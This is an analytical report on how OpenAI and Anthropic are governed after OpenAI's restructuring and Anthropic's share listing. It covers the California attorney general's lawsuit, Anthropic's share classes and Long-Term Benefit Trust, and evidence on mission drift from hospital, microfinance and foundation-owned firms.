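California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized." A year later, his complaint describes a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." If that is true, the concessions did not do what he said they would. The complaint also includes a sentence warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control," which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same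 sentence appears in the statement that Christiano, one of the charity's directors, published on joining the board.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The claim of constructive engagement contradicts the complaint, and a court could test it by examining what OpenAI handed over.

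OpenAI is right that it is not the only company facing a complaint. In another November complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups including Public Citizen target OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. But of these companies, only OpenAI had promised two states that its directors would ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions.

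The opening paragraphs of Bonta's complaint rely on OpenAI's public assurances and the danger of its tests, which are probably easier to prove, and do not cite that promise or the memorandum. Unlike a nuisance claim, a claim that OpenAI breached the mission-only rule would require the state to show that a decision reached the directors, that they gave weight to profit, and that the decision counted as a "safety and security" matter, a term whose scope OpenAI has not publicly explained.

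Bonta has other options under the memorandum. Clause 24 sends disputes over its terms to the San Francisco court where he has now sued, and clause 28 reserves all the state's other rights. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes the Economic Security Project, has urged him to revisit the agreement. He cannot cancel it alone, because clause 27 requires both sides' consent. But his promise not to object to the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information, so evidence that it had withheld important facts would give him grounds to argue that the promise no longer binds him.

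Naming the charity as a defendant means a court order could bind the body that appoints the company's directors, as well as the company itself. But any penalty the charity pays would come from assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect for the public.

### The charity's money and the share listing

The charity's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all that money bought new shares, the charity's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3% of the company but rose in value to roughly $190 billion.

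The charity's smaller stake slightly weakens its control. Shareholders who want to remove a company director against the charity's wishes now need about 86% of the other shares, down from about 90%.

In March the OpenAI Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of its wealth, on areas including health research, the economic effects of AI and making society more resilient to AI. At that pace, it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion it promised in October 2025. Despite its name, the foundation is a public charity for tax purposes, so it is exempt from the US rule that generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. Under that rule, it would have to pay out around $9.5 billion a year.

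The slow start has reasonable explanations. The charity made its first full-time hires only that March, and its wealth is mostly in shares of an unlisted company. Selling them would further reduce its stake. But Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of the year. If he is right, money the charity spends in the 2040s will come too late to prepare people for it.

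Critics also worry that the charity may pay for things the company would otherwise have paid for. In June, the charity became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. OpenAI has separately proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake, but has not made clear whether its own share would come from new stock or from existing holders such as the charity. If the charity supplied the shares, it would bear a cost that the company's other investors would not.

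OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. If the listing creates new stock that can vote on directors, OpenAI will probably need the charity's written approval. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the charity's special voting rights and the SSC's contract will survive the listing. The charity could make their survival a condition of its approval, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

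## Can a company with no charity behind it bind itself to a safety mission?

California and Delaware could set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring because their attorneys general supervise charities. Anthropic has never been controlled by a charity. Former OpenAI employees founded it as a for-profit company in 2021, so no public official has a special duty to protect its mission, and the founders had to design their own constraints. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and it gained many new shareholders who will want a return.

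### What benefit status requires

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must balance profit against other interests, including the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares, describes that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. The law does not set how much weight each interest gets, so a board could hold back a model for a year or release it the next morning and claim in either case to have balanced them.

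Besides a report to shareholders every two years, the main check on the directors is a shareholder lawsuit. The listing made such a suit much easier to bring by lowering the minimum holding required to sue from 2% of Anthropic's stock (roughly $28 billion) to $2 million, about 22,500 shares at the November 20 closing price. The trust meant to guard the mission probably can't bring one, because it owns a single share with no economic value.

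A shareholder who won in court could hope for an order against the decision but probably not for money from the directors. Since 2020, Delaware has treated a failure to balance properly as neither bad faith nor disloyalty, unless the company's charter says otherwise. Most Delaware companies shield their directors from paying damages for anything less serious than those two.

A company can also stop being a PBC if its board proposes the change and shareholders approve it. Delaware used to require approval from two-thirds of the shares, but in 2020 it reduced this to a simple majority, the same as for most charter changes. A company can set a higher threshold in its charter.

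A company can drop its legal commitment to a public purpose without the public knowing, as Elon Musk's xAI did. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. By May 9, 2024, xAI had given up the status, although Nevada still required a two-thirds vote to do so. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI in a California court for abandoning its mission. The public learned of xAI's change only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. No regulator had to approve the change, and the people xAI's public purpose was supposed to benefit had no vote.

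Anthropic's founders have enough votes to approve a charter change without other shareholders, but the board must propose the change first, and a trust elects most of the board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. Anthropic's benefit status is therefore safer than xAI's was, mainly because of the trust rather than PBC law.

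### The trust and the five classes of shares

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) during a 2023 funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter to give the trust its own class of stock, which let it elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company has had five classes of shares since its listing.

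| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
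| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust has places for five trustees, who choose their own successors by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. One place was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other four trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Only Shah was among the original five trustees.

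Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four is known mainly for safety work. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who now sits on the board of OpenAI's charity.

The trust nominally elects four of the seven directors, but it elects only three on its own, according to the filing described in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026). It nominates the fourth but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on this committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic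 is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company," and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, which gives a founder a say over the seat the trust needs for a majority.

The trust has also made little use of its right to choose a majority of the board. It filled a fourth seat in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, but in May another of its directors, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned. The trustees had still not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. For at least four months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie.

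### Can investors still dissolve the trust?

Anthropic set up the trust so that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by a Yale law professor and lawyers from the company's law firm. The account calls this "a kind of failsafe" for investors. The required supermajority would grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and the need for commitment increased.

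Anthropic did not publish the percentages of stockholder votes needed to overrule the trustees, and the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders therefore could not tell how easily stockholders could do so. A threshold of 60% would make the trust little more than an advisory group, while 95% would make it almost permanent. The pre-listing charter did not answer the question, because it contained no such override. Its only procedure for converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. As loops concluded, the investors' power to overrule the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

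The share terms on the cover of the October filing leave unclear whether the clause survives. They say the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions, and they mention no right of investors to end it. Mowshowitz, who went through the whole filing, describes a different override: the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. This fits the purpose of the employees' Class E stock. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described that stock in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as a vote on specified protections.

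It is therefore unconfirmed whether the 2023 clause survives, but the new share structure would make it hard for outside investors to use anyway. If the clause counts votes, the founders can block its use with their 50.1% of the votes. If it counts all shares, voting or not, Amazon and Google could together block its use at any threshold above 72%, because they own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company. Public shareholders could dissolve the trust only with help from the founders or Anthropic's largest business partners.

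The filing also covers the possibility that the trust's share disappears or goes to someone who does not support the mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. They would be in the same position as the directors of any other PBC.

### Who wins a disagreement

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would earn a lot of money, but the trustees think it is too dangerous to release. They can advise the board and replace directors if the board ignores them, but they cannot order the company to stop. Popular AI notes that the filing expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy.

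Their three secure seats are not a majority. If the seventh director agrees with them, the board can stop the release by four votes to three, and could dismiss the chief executive. If that seat is empty, a vote to stop could end in a tie, which favors release because management may not need a vote to go ahead. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such a decision to go to the board. At OpenAI, by contrast, a committee of the charity's board has the written power to halt a model.

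The seventh director would be the most important person in this dispute and could be hard to remove, because the trust cannot do it alone. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point to the Associated Press. He said trustees who disagree with the directors have to go to the effort of removing them, and "they may not be able to remove a majority."

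| Who disagrees | Likely winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investors against founders and trustees | Founders and trustees | Between them they elect every director |
| Trustees against founders | Founders, unless the seventh director sides with the trustees | The trust controls only three seats outright |
| Trustees and investors against founders | The same as without the investors | Class A cannot outvote the founders' share |
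| Founders and employees against trustees | Founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | Together they can overrule the trust |
| Founders against one another | Investors gain the most | The founders' share then copies the public vote |

Under the arrangement in the last row, a majority of the founders must agree on how to vote their joint share. If they cannot, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A splits 60 to 40, so does the founders' share, and ordinary shareholders decide the result. As long as a majority of the founders agrees, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome," as Anthropic warns them in the filing.

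The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, but only about a third of the board would face election each year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust is therefore mainly a succession plan. It can hinder the founders in only a few situations while they stay united, but it becomes powerful when they leave.

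Some investors have influence that doesn't come from votes. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Google has promised up to $10 billion in further financing, subject to conditions. The chipmaker AMD will invest up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic takes delivery of its chips. Zinner notes that these contracts don't show that any supplier has pressured Anthropic. But Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023 helped defeat the board, even though Microsoft had no vote there.

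### Do employees with shares pull a company towards profit?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that all of these structures are unlikely to hold and that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. It attributes the pressure to employees as much as investors. AI companies pay employees partly in shares, which gives them a reason to want higher profits. These employees, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders," can also insist on higher profits because the companies depend on them and they could easily find work elsewhere.

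The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 is the obvious example of shares influencing employees, though money was probably not their only motive. Shares influence some people less than others, and other OpenAI staff have acted against their financial interests, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign away the right to criticize the company.

The argument is more troubling for Anthropic than it was before the listing. If Mowshowitz is right, employees now give one of the two approvals needed to overrule the trust. Their Class E stock has no financial value, but many of them also own ordinary shares, which do have value. Anthropic has therefore given a formal role in protecting the mission to the group that, according to the chapter, is most likely to weaken it. Employees have not yet had to choose between the mission and the value of their shares, so there is no vote to judge them by.

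The founders have a similar interest. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the November 20 price, and has pledged to give away 80% of this wealth. A founder who keeps the other 20% would still have more than $4 billion in Anthropic stock. The pledge reduces the personal gain from a reckless release. It may also make founders feel more virtuous about seeking a higher share price, because most of the increase would go to good causes.

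### The guardians of Ben & Jerry's

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard researchers Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that the people appointed to protect a mission may do too much as well as too little, which is most critics' worry. They study "self-appointed mission guardians," who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They found only three companies where such guardians faced investors with sharply different interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Other foundation-controlled companies either have no outside investors or have missions that fit well with profit.

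When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to protect the company's progressive character. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while a separate board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Nine of the board's eleven seats belonged to directors who elected one another, and only a majority of those nine could ask for one of them to be removed.

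Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In July 2021, the board decided that selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories was inconsistent with its values, and that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever objected. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that the brand would stay in Israel by other means, and the board told NBC that it had not approved the addition.

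Several US states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the board and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, so the board's attempt to stop those sales made them more secure. In 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into another company so that the board could no longer cause it such trouble. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

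They see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, then lost their seats, and researchers with a reputation for caution later left to start competing companies. The authors think this is less likely to happen at Anthropic because of its investor override, which they call a "kill switch." Trustees who know that investors can remove them should be more careful. The authors accept that such trustees are also more likely to do too little.

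Fried discloses in the paper that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of these disputes, but he doesn't name the dispute or the side that engaged him. His involvement is a reason to check how he interprets contested events, though not to dismiss the analysis, which relies heavily on public contracts and court papers. For example, he presents the boycott as outside the board's historical mission, which was one of the points the board and Unilever disputed.

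Two failures are also a small sample, and their causes are disputable. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost billions in market value during the conflict and that its chief executive resigned. But investors were also angry about Unilever's attempt in January 2022 to buy the drugmaker GSK's consumer health business for £50 billion. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have become safer if the directors had never acted.

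Another reading of both cases is that the boards failed because they had too few powers. The Ben & Jerry's board could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the business and could undo it. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not make the staff stay. Each board had one dramatic power and little control over what happened next. A right to delay a decision or demand information might have served them better than the right to start a public fight. Anthropic's trust has some of the same weakness, since its main power is to replace directors. It also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops.

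Fried and Reiter published in May 2026, before Anthropic filed its share terms. Their case for the kill switch depends on investors having it. If the founders and employees now hold it, it protects investors much less and does more to strengthen the people the trust is supposed to watch. Their warning to regulators applies whoever holds the switch. They argue that guardians at one or two companies will bring little social benefit, because competitors will take whatever profitable work those companies turn down.

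### Can a trust matter if it rarely acts?

Defenders of such bodies reply that nobody should judge these bodies by how often they intervene, because managers who know that trustees can replace directors will consult the trustees early and drop the worst ideas before a conflict begins. In line with this view, Anthropic describes the trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. The lawyers' 2023 account was more modest and called the trust an experiment.

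Ben & Jerry's offers some support. According to the board's lawsuit against Unilever, which is not a neutral source, the company's chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and break with the social mission, and Unilever agreed to keep the plant open. This happened without a public fight, thirteen years before the boycott. OpenAI's safety committee is a closer parallel. Its chair testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and met no resistance.

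The defenders' claim is hard to test because a trust with great quiet influence looks the same from outside as a trust with none. To tell them apart, the public would need to know what the trustees asked for and what the company then did. But the trust does not have to make public filings, and its known acts are mostly appointments. If Anthropic published a yearly list of the decisions on which it consulted the trustees, even without details, outsiders could start to test the claim.

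A stock market listing may help a little. Gadinis expects a listed Anthropic to disclose much more, partly because the law requires it and partly because investors will keep asking questions. Most of those questions will be about money, but a dispute between the trust and the board could affect the share price, which would make it harder to hide.

### The pause that Anthropic promised and the one it took

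In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their dangers. The promise was voluntary but unusually specific, and other companies copied parts of the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that no longer firmly commits the company to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving safety.

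Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training while its competitors went ahead. This is a serious argument, because if the most careful company stops, others may reach dangerous capabilities first with worse safeguards. But every company in a race can say the same, and Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise, then dropped it as it was becoming more likely to matter.

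The trust did not prevent this. Under the earlier policy, changes needed approval from the board, which had to consult the trust first. Directors chosen by the trust held at most half the filled seats at the time. The trustees have not published their advice, so they may have opposed the change, supported it for Kaplan's reasons, or had little to say. None of the other powers described here would have helped an objector much. A shareholder could hardly show that no reasonable director would have approved the new policy, and the beneficiaries of the mission could not sue at all. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish a reason when they materially change their safety frameworks, but it lets them make the change.

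Anthropic moved in the other direction in the autumn. On November 30, ten days after the share sale closed, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as intended), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

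Mowshowitz had read the October filing as notice to investors that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own, at some commercial cost. Anthropic's structure made this easier because shareholders who disliked the delay could sell their stock but not outvote the founders.

The six-week delay may have little effect on the dangers. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors have not agreed to stop. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it doesn't measure the security improvements Anthropic's engineers may make in the extra time, which could be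 worth more than the postponement.

Amodei presented the delay as the company's decision, and no trustee appears to have said publicly what part the trust played in it. The 2023 policy would have required a pause under stated conditions, whatever the chief executive thought. The November 2026 pause depended on his judgment, and he can end it in January without asking the trustees.

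## What do conversions and mission drift outside AI show?

OpenAI has had its present structure only since October 2025, and Anthropic has had public shareholders for only a few weeks. Nobody can compare either one with an identical company with a different structure. Older industries offer better evidence. Hundreds of American hospitals have changed from nonprofit to for-profit ownership, charities that lend to the poor have become banks, and Danish foundations have owned companies for generations.

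### Hospitals that became for-profit

In 2014 Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published a study in the medical journal JAMA of 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010. They matched these with 631 nonconverting hospitals of similar size and type in the same markets. They compared the two years before each conversion with the two years after, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*.

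Margins, meaning net income as a share of revenue, rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others, according to the medical news site Healio (2014). The change at the other hospitals is an estimate of what would have happened without conversion, so the study's estimate of the effect of conversion is the remaining 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.1). Death rates among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, did not meaningfully change, and neither did the proportion of poor or minority patients.

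Jha concluded that profit status is "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014). The data do not support such a broad conclusion. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* notes that the study had no reliable measure of charity care and may not apply to patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. Those are the patients a profit-seeking owner has most reason to avoid. The converting hospitals also started with lower margins than the others, so some might have recovered under their old owners.

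*Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) examines these less profitable patients and services at 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019. Of these hospitals, 509 converted. Struggling hospitals are more likely to convert, so a simple comparison could mistake earlier problems for effects of conversion. The researchers therefore used differences in state law. Some states made conversions harder, often by requiring approval from the attorney general or a health agency, and hospitals there were much less likely to convert. If these laws affect hospitals only by preventing conversions, researchers can use them to estimate the effect of conversion itself.

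On this evidence, converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer Medicaid patients and cut back on social workers. They performed more of the profitable kinds of surgery. Patient satisfaction fell, and emergency rooms at nearby nonprofit hospitals got busier.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because death rates among Medicare patients can stay the same while a hospital cuts services that other people rely on. They do differ on money, since Herpfer and colleagues found that higher taxes and lost public support canceled out the financial gains. Their method cannot fully separate the effects of the profit motive from those of joining a hospital chain, because 57% of the converting hospitals were independent before conversion and only 17% were afterwards.

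An outsider checking a converted AI lab should therefore look first at work that earns no revenue, such as research on dangers no customer has asked about, or help for independent investigators. A company could cut both without lowering its models' scores on published safety tests. Staff may notice such cuts early. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said staffing levels were unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofit ones. The study didn't compare hospitals before and after a conversion, so it can't show that ownership caused the difference. But an annual anonymous survey of an AI company's safety staff would be a cheap way to track whether they see similar problems.

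Tax law gave the nonprofit hospitals a more specific reason to serve the public than most AI charities have. Herpfer and colleagues note that the services hospitals cut after converting were ones they had needed to provide to keep their tax exemption. No tax rule lists the safety work an AI charity must do.

### Did lenders to the poor move to richer customers?

Microfinance institutions make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities and later became companies. In this field, mission drift usually means moving towards better-off customers, who are cheaper to serve because they borrow more. If arranging any loan costs $20, that is 20% of a $100 loan but only 2% of a $1,000 loan.

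In *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) tested for mission drift with 11 years of data on lenders in many countries. They mainly measured average loan size, assuming that poorer people borrow less. They also looked at whether lenders were moving from groups to individuals, from the countryside to cities, and away from women. The average loan had not grown across the industry, and lenders had not shifted towards individuals or cities. But lenders whose profits or costs rose tended to make larger loans.

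A lender with no shareholders can still drift from its mission because it cannot afford to serve its original customers, and an AI charity can drift because it cannot afford computing. Mersland and Strøm recommended paying more attention to efficiency, which would also help a lab that can do useful safety research on small models. It would help much less if the lab believes it has to build the most powerful models itself.

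Loan size is an imperfect measure. *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?*, from CGAP, a research group that promotes financial services for the poor, explains that lenders keep a client's first loans small to limit their risk and lend more after the client has repaid. If 100 people borrow $100 each this year and $200 each next year, the average loan doubles even though the borrowers are the same. The data also covered only lenders that had been rated, so they probably left out many of the smallest.

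The lender Compartamos shows what the measure can miss. It began in Mexico in 1990 as a charity and later became a bank. In April 2007 its owners sold about 30% of its shares on the stock market for roughly $450 million, none of which went to the bank. The World Bank's investment arm, the founding charity and the American nonprofit Accion had owned about two-thirds of the shares. Private investors, including the bank's directors and managers, had owned most of the rest.

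Compartamos still made small loans, mostly to women, so loan size would have shown little drift. The dispute was about the price of the loans, which cost borrowers around 100% a year in interest and tax. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, compared Compartamos to the moneylenders that microfinance was supposed to replace. Defenders answered that high profits would attract capital and competitors, so that more poor people could borrow.

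A later experiment supported neither side's strongest claims. Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2015) studied the bank's expansion in the state of Sonora, where it offered loans only in randomly chosen areas. They found modest benefits, no transformation of borrowers' lives and little sign of harm. The experiment measured the effect of the loans, not of the share listing, so it can't show whether a charity would have charged less.

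An AI company could change in the same way, keeping its stated purpose and its users while raising prices or closing off its research. A watchdog that tracked only one measure might miss this. For example, the share of a company's computing that goes to safety research is easy to quantify, but it measures the resources the company commits, not whether the work makes its models safer.

### Blue Cross, edX and .org

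Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, took a route much like OpenAI's. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about 20% of it to the public. Blue Cross argued that it had not converted, because the parent remained a nonprofit, and so did not have to give its value to charity. State officials and consumer groups disagreed. When Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, more than $3 billion went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

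These foundations had their own boards and could spend their money without asking WellPoint. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) quotes Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, who contrasts this independence with OpenAI and its charity: "They're tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles." Nothing about AI prevents California from asking for the same separation. The OpenAI Foundation could gradually sell some of its shares and appoint directors who have no role at the company.

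But although separation protected the money, it did not restrain the company's conduct. In 2010 the insurer, by then called Anthem Blue Cross, announced premium increases of up to 39% for some customers. The foundations could pay for research on health costs, but they had no power to stop the increases. This may be acceptable for a health charity, because its money can buy care elsewhere. A fully separate OpenAI Foundation would be better at making grants but less able to supervise OpenAI.

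Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up edX in 2012 as a nonprofit platform for online courses. In 2021 they sold it for $800 million to 2U, a listed education company, which promised to run edX as a public benefit company and to keep a free way to take courses. 2U borrowed heavily for the purchase. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2024 and emerged that September owned by its lenders and bondholders.

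The universities' nonprofit, now called Axim Collaborative, kept the proceeds because it was paid in cash. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly shares in the company it supervises, so the company's collapse would hurt the charity when the public most needed it. The bankruptcy also shows that a charity must consider later owners it did not choose. A buyer can promise to restrict access to a dangerous model, but if it goes bankrupt, its creditors may want to sell the model to the highest bidder. Losing a course platform would inconvenience students, but nobody could recall a model's weights once the wrong buyer had copied them.

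In the third case, an outside body stopped the sale. In November 2019, the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry runs more than ten million internet addresses, many of which belong to charities. It would have become a for-profit business with $360 million of debt. Ethos offered to limit price increases for eight years and to create a council that could veto certain policies.

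Under the registry's contract, the sale needed the consent of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. In April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse. His office supervises ICANN because it is a California charity. Two weeks later ICANN's board rejected the sale, citing the debt, the change from a nonprofit to an owner that would answer to investors, and doubts that the proposed council would be independent enough.

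The attorney general could act through ICANN because ICANN had the right to reject the .org sale. His successor's agreement with OpenAI gives the state no such right. An AI charity can copy the .org arrangement by signing contracts that require a third party's consent to a sale before anyone makes an offer. But ICANN only had to preserve a working service, and blocking a sale does not keep an AI lab at the front of its field. If the lab needs billions of dollars for computing, its researchers may leave for a company that has the money.

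### Companies that foundations own

The most encouraging evidence comes from Denmark, where nonprofits known as industrial foundations own many large businesses. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with other Danish firms between 2003 and 2012. It estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of the others.

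Much of this gap arises because founders typically give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, perhaps 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed young never become foundation-owned. But a large difference remains among companies that reached the age of 30. About 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by the age of 60, compared with 80% of the rest. Even this comparison may overstate the effect of foundation ownership, because founders may choose this form for businesses that were already stable, as Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge.

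The foundation-owned companies also relied less on debt and kept their managers longer. But after a year of losses, their managers left more often than managers at family firms. In an earlier study, *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, Thomsen (1996) found that among Denmark's 300 largest companies, those owned by foundations performed slightly better than those with other owners.

These results provide little evidence about whether a foundation can restrain a profitable company. An industrial foundation's main aim is usually to preserve the business, so a long-lived company counts as a success by definition. Thomsen and colleagues also excluded foundations whose charitable work came before their business, which are the ones most like OpenAI's charity.

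Eldar and Ørberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, distinguish nonprofits that own a company to earn money for good causes from those that own one to control how it behaves. In the first case, a more profitable company usually serves the mission better. In the second, the nonprofit may have to make the company give up profit. The table applies this distinction to four well-known companies and OpenAI.

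| Company | Who controls it | What the mission needs from the company | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation | A stable business, and money for research and other grants | Yes |
| Hershey | A trust | Money for a children's school | Yes |
| Bosch | A trust with about 93% of the votes | Money for the charitable foundation that owns about 94% of the shares | None |
| Mozilla | A foundation | Software that keeps the internet open | None |
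| OpenAI | A charity | AI that benefits humanity, even at the cost of profit | Yes |

OpenAI is the only one of the five with both outside investors and a mission that may require it to turn down its most profitable work. Fried and Reiter argue that Hershey and Novo Nordisk should therefore not reassure OpenAI's investors. By the same reasoning, people who rely on OpenAI's charity to restrain the company should worry, because the Danish foundations have rarely had to choose between their missions and profit.

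A foundation can keep control of a company with a minority stake, as Novo Nordisk's does. It owns about 28% of the shares, close to the OpenAI charity's original 26%, but has about 77% of the votes. When the company was losing ground in diabetes drugs in the 1990s and 2000s, the foundation refused to sell it. The company kept working on a risky class of drugs that several competitors had abandoned, which led to Ozempic and Wegovy.

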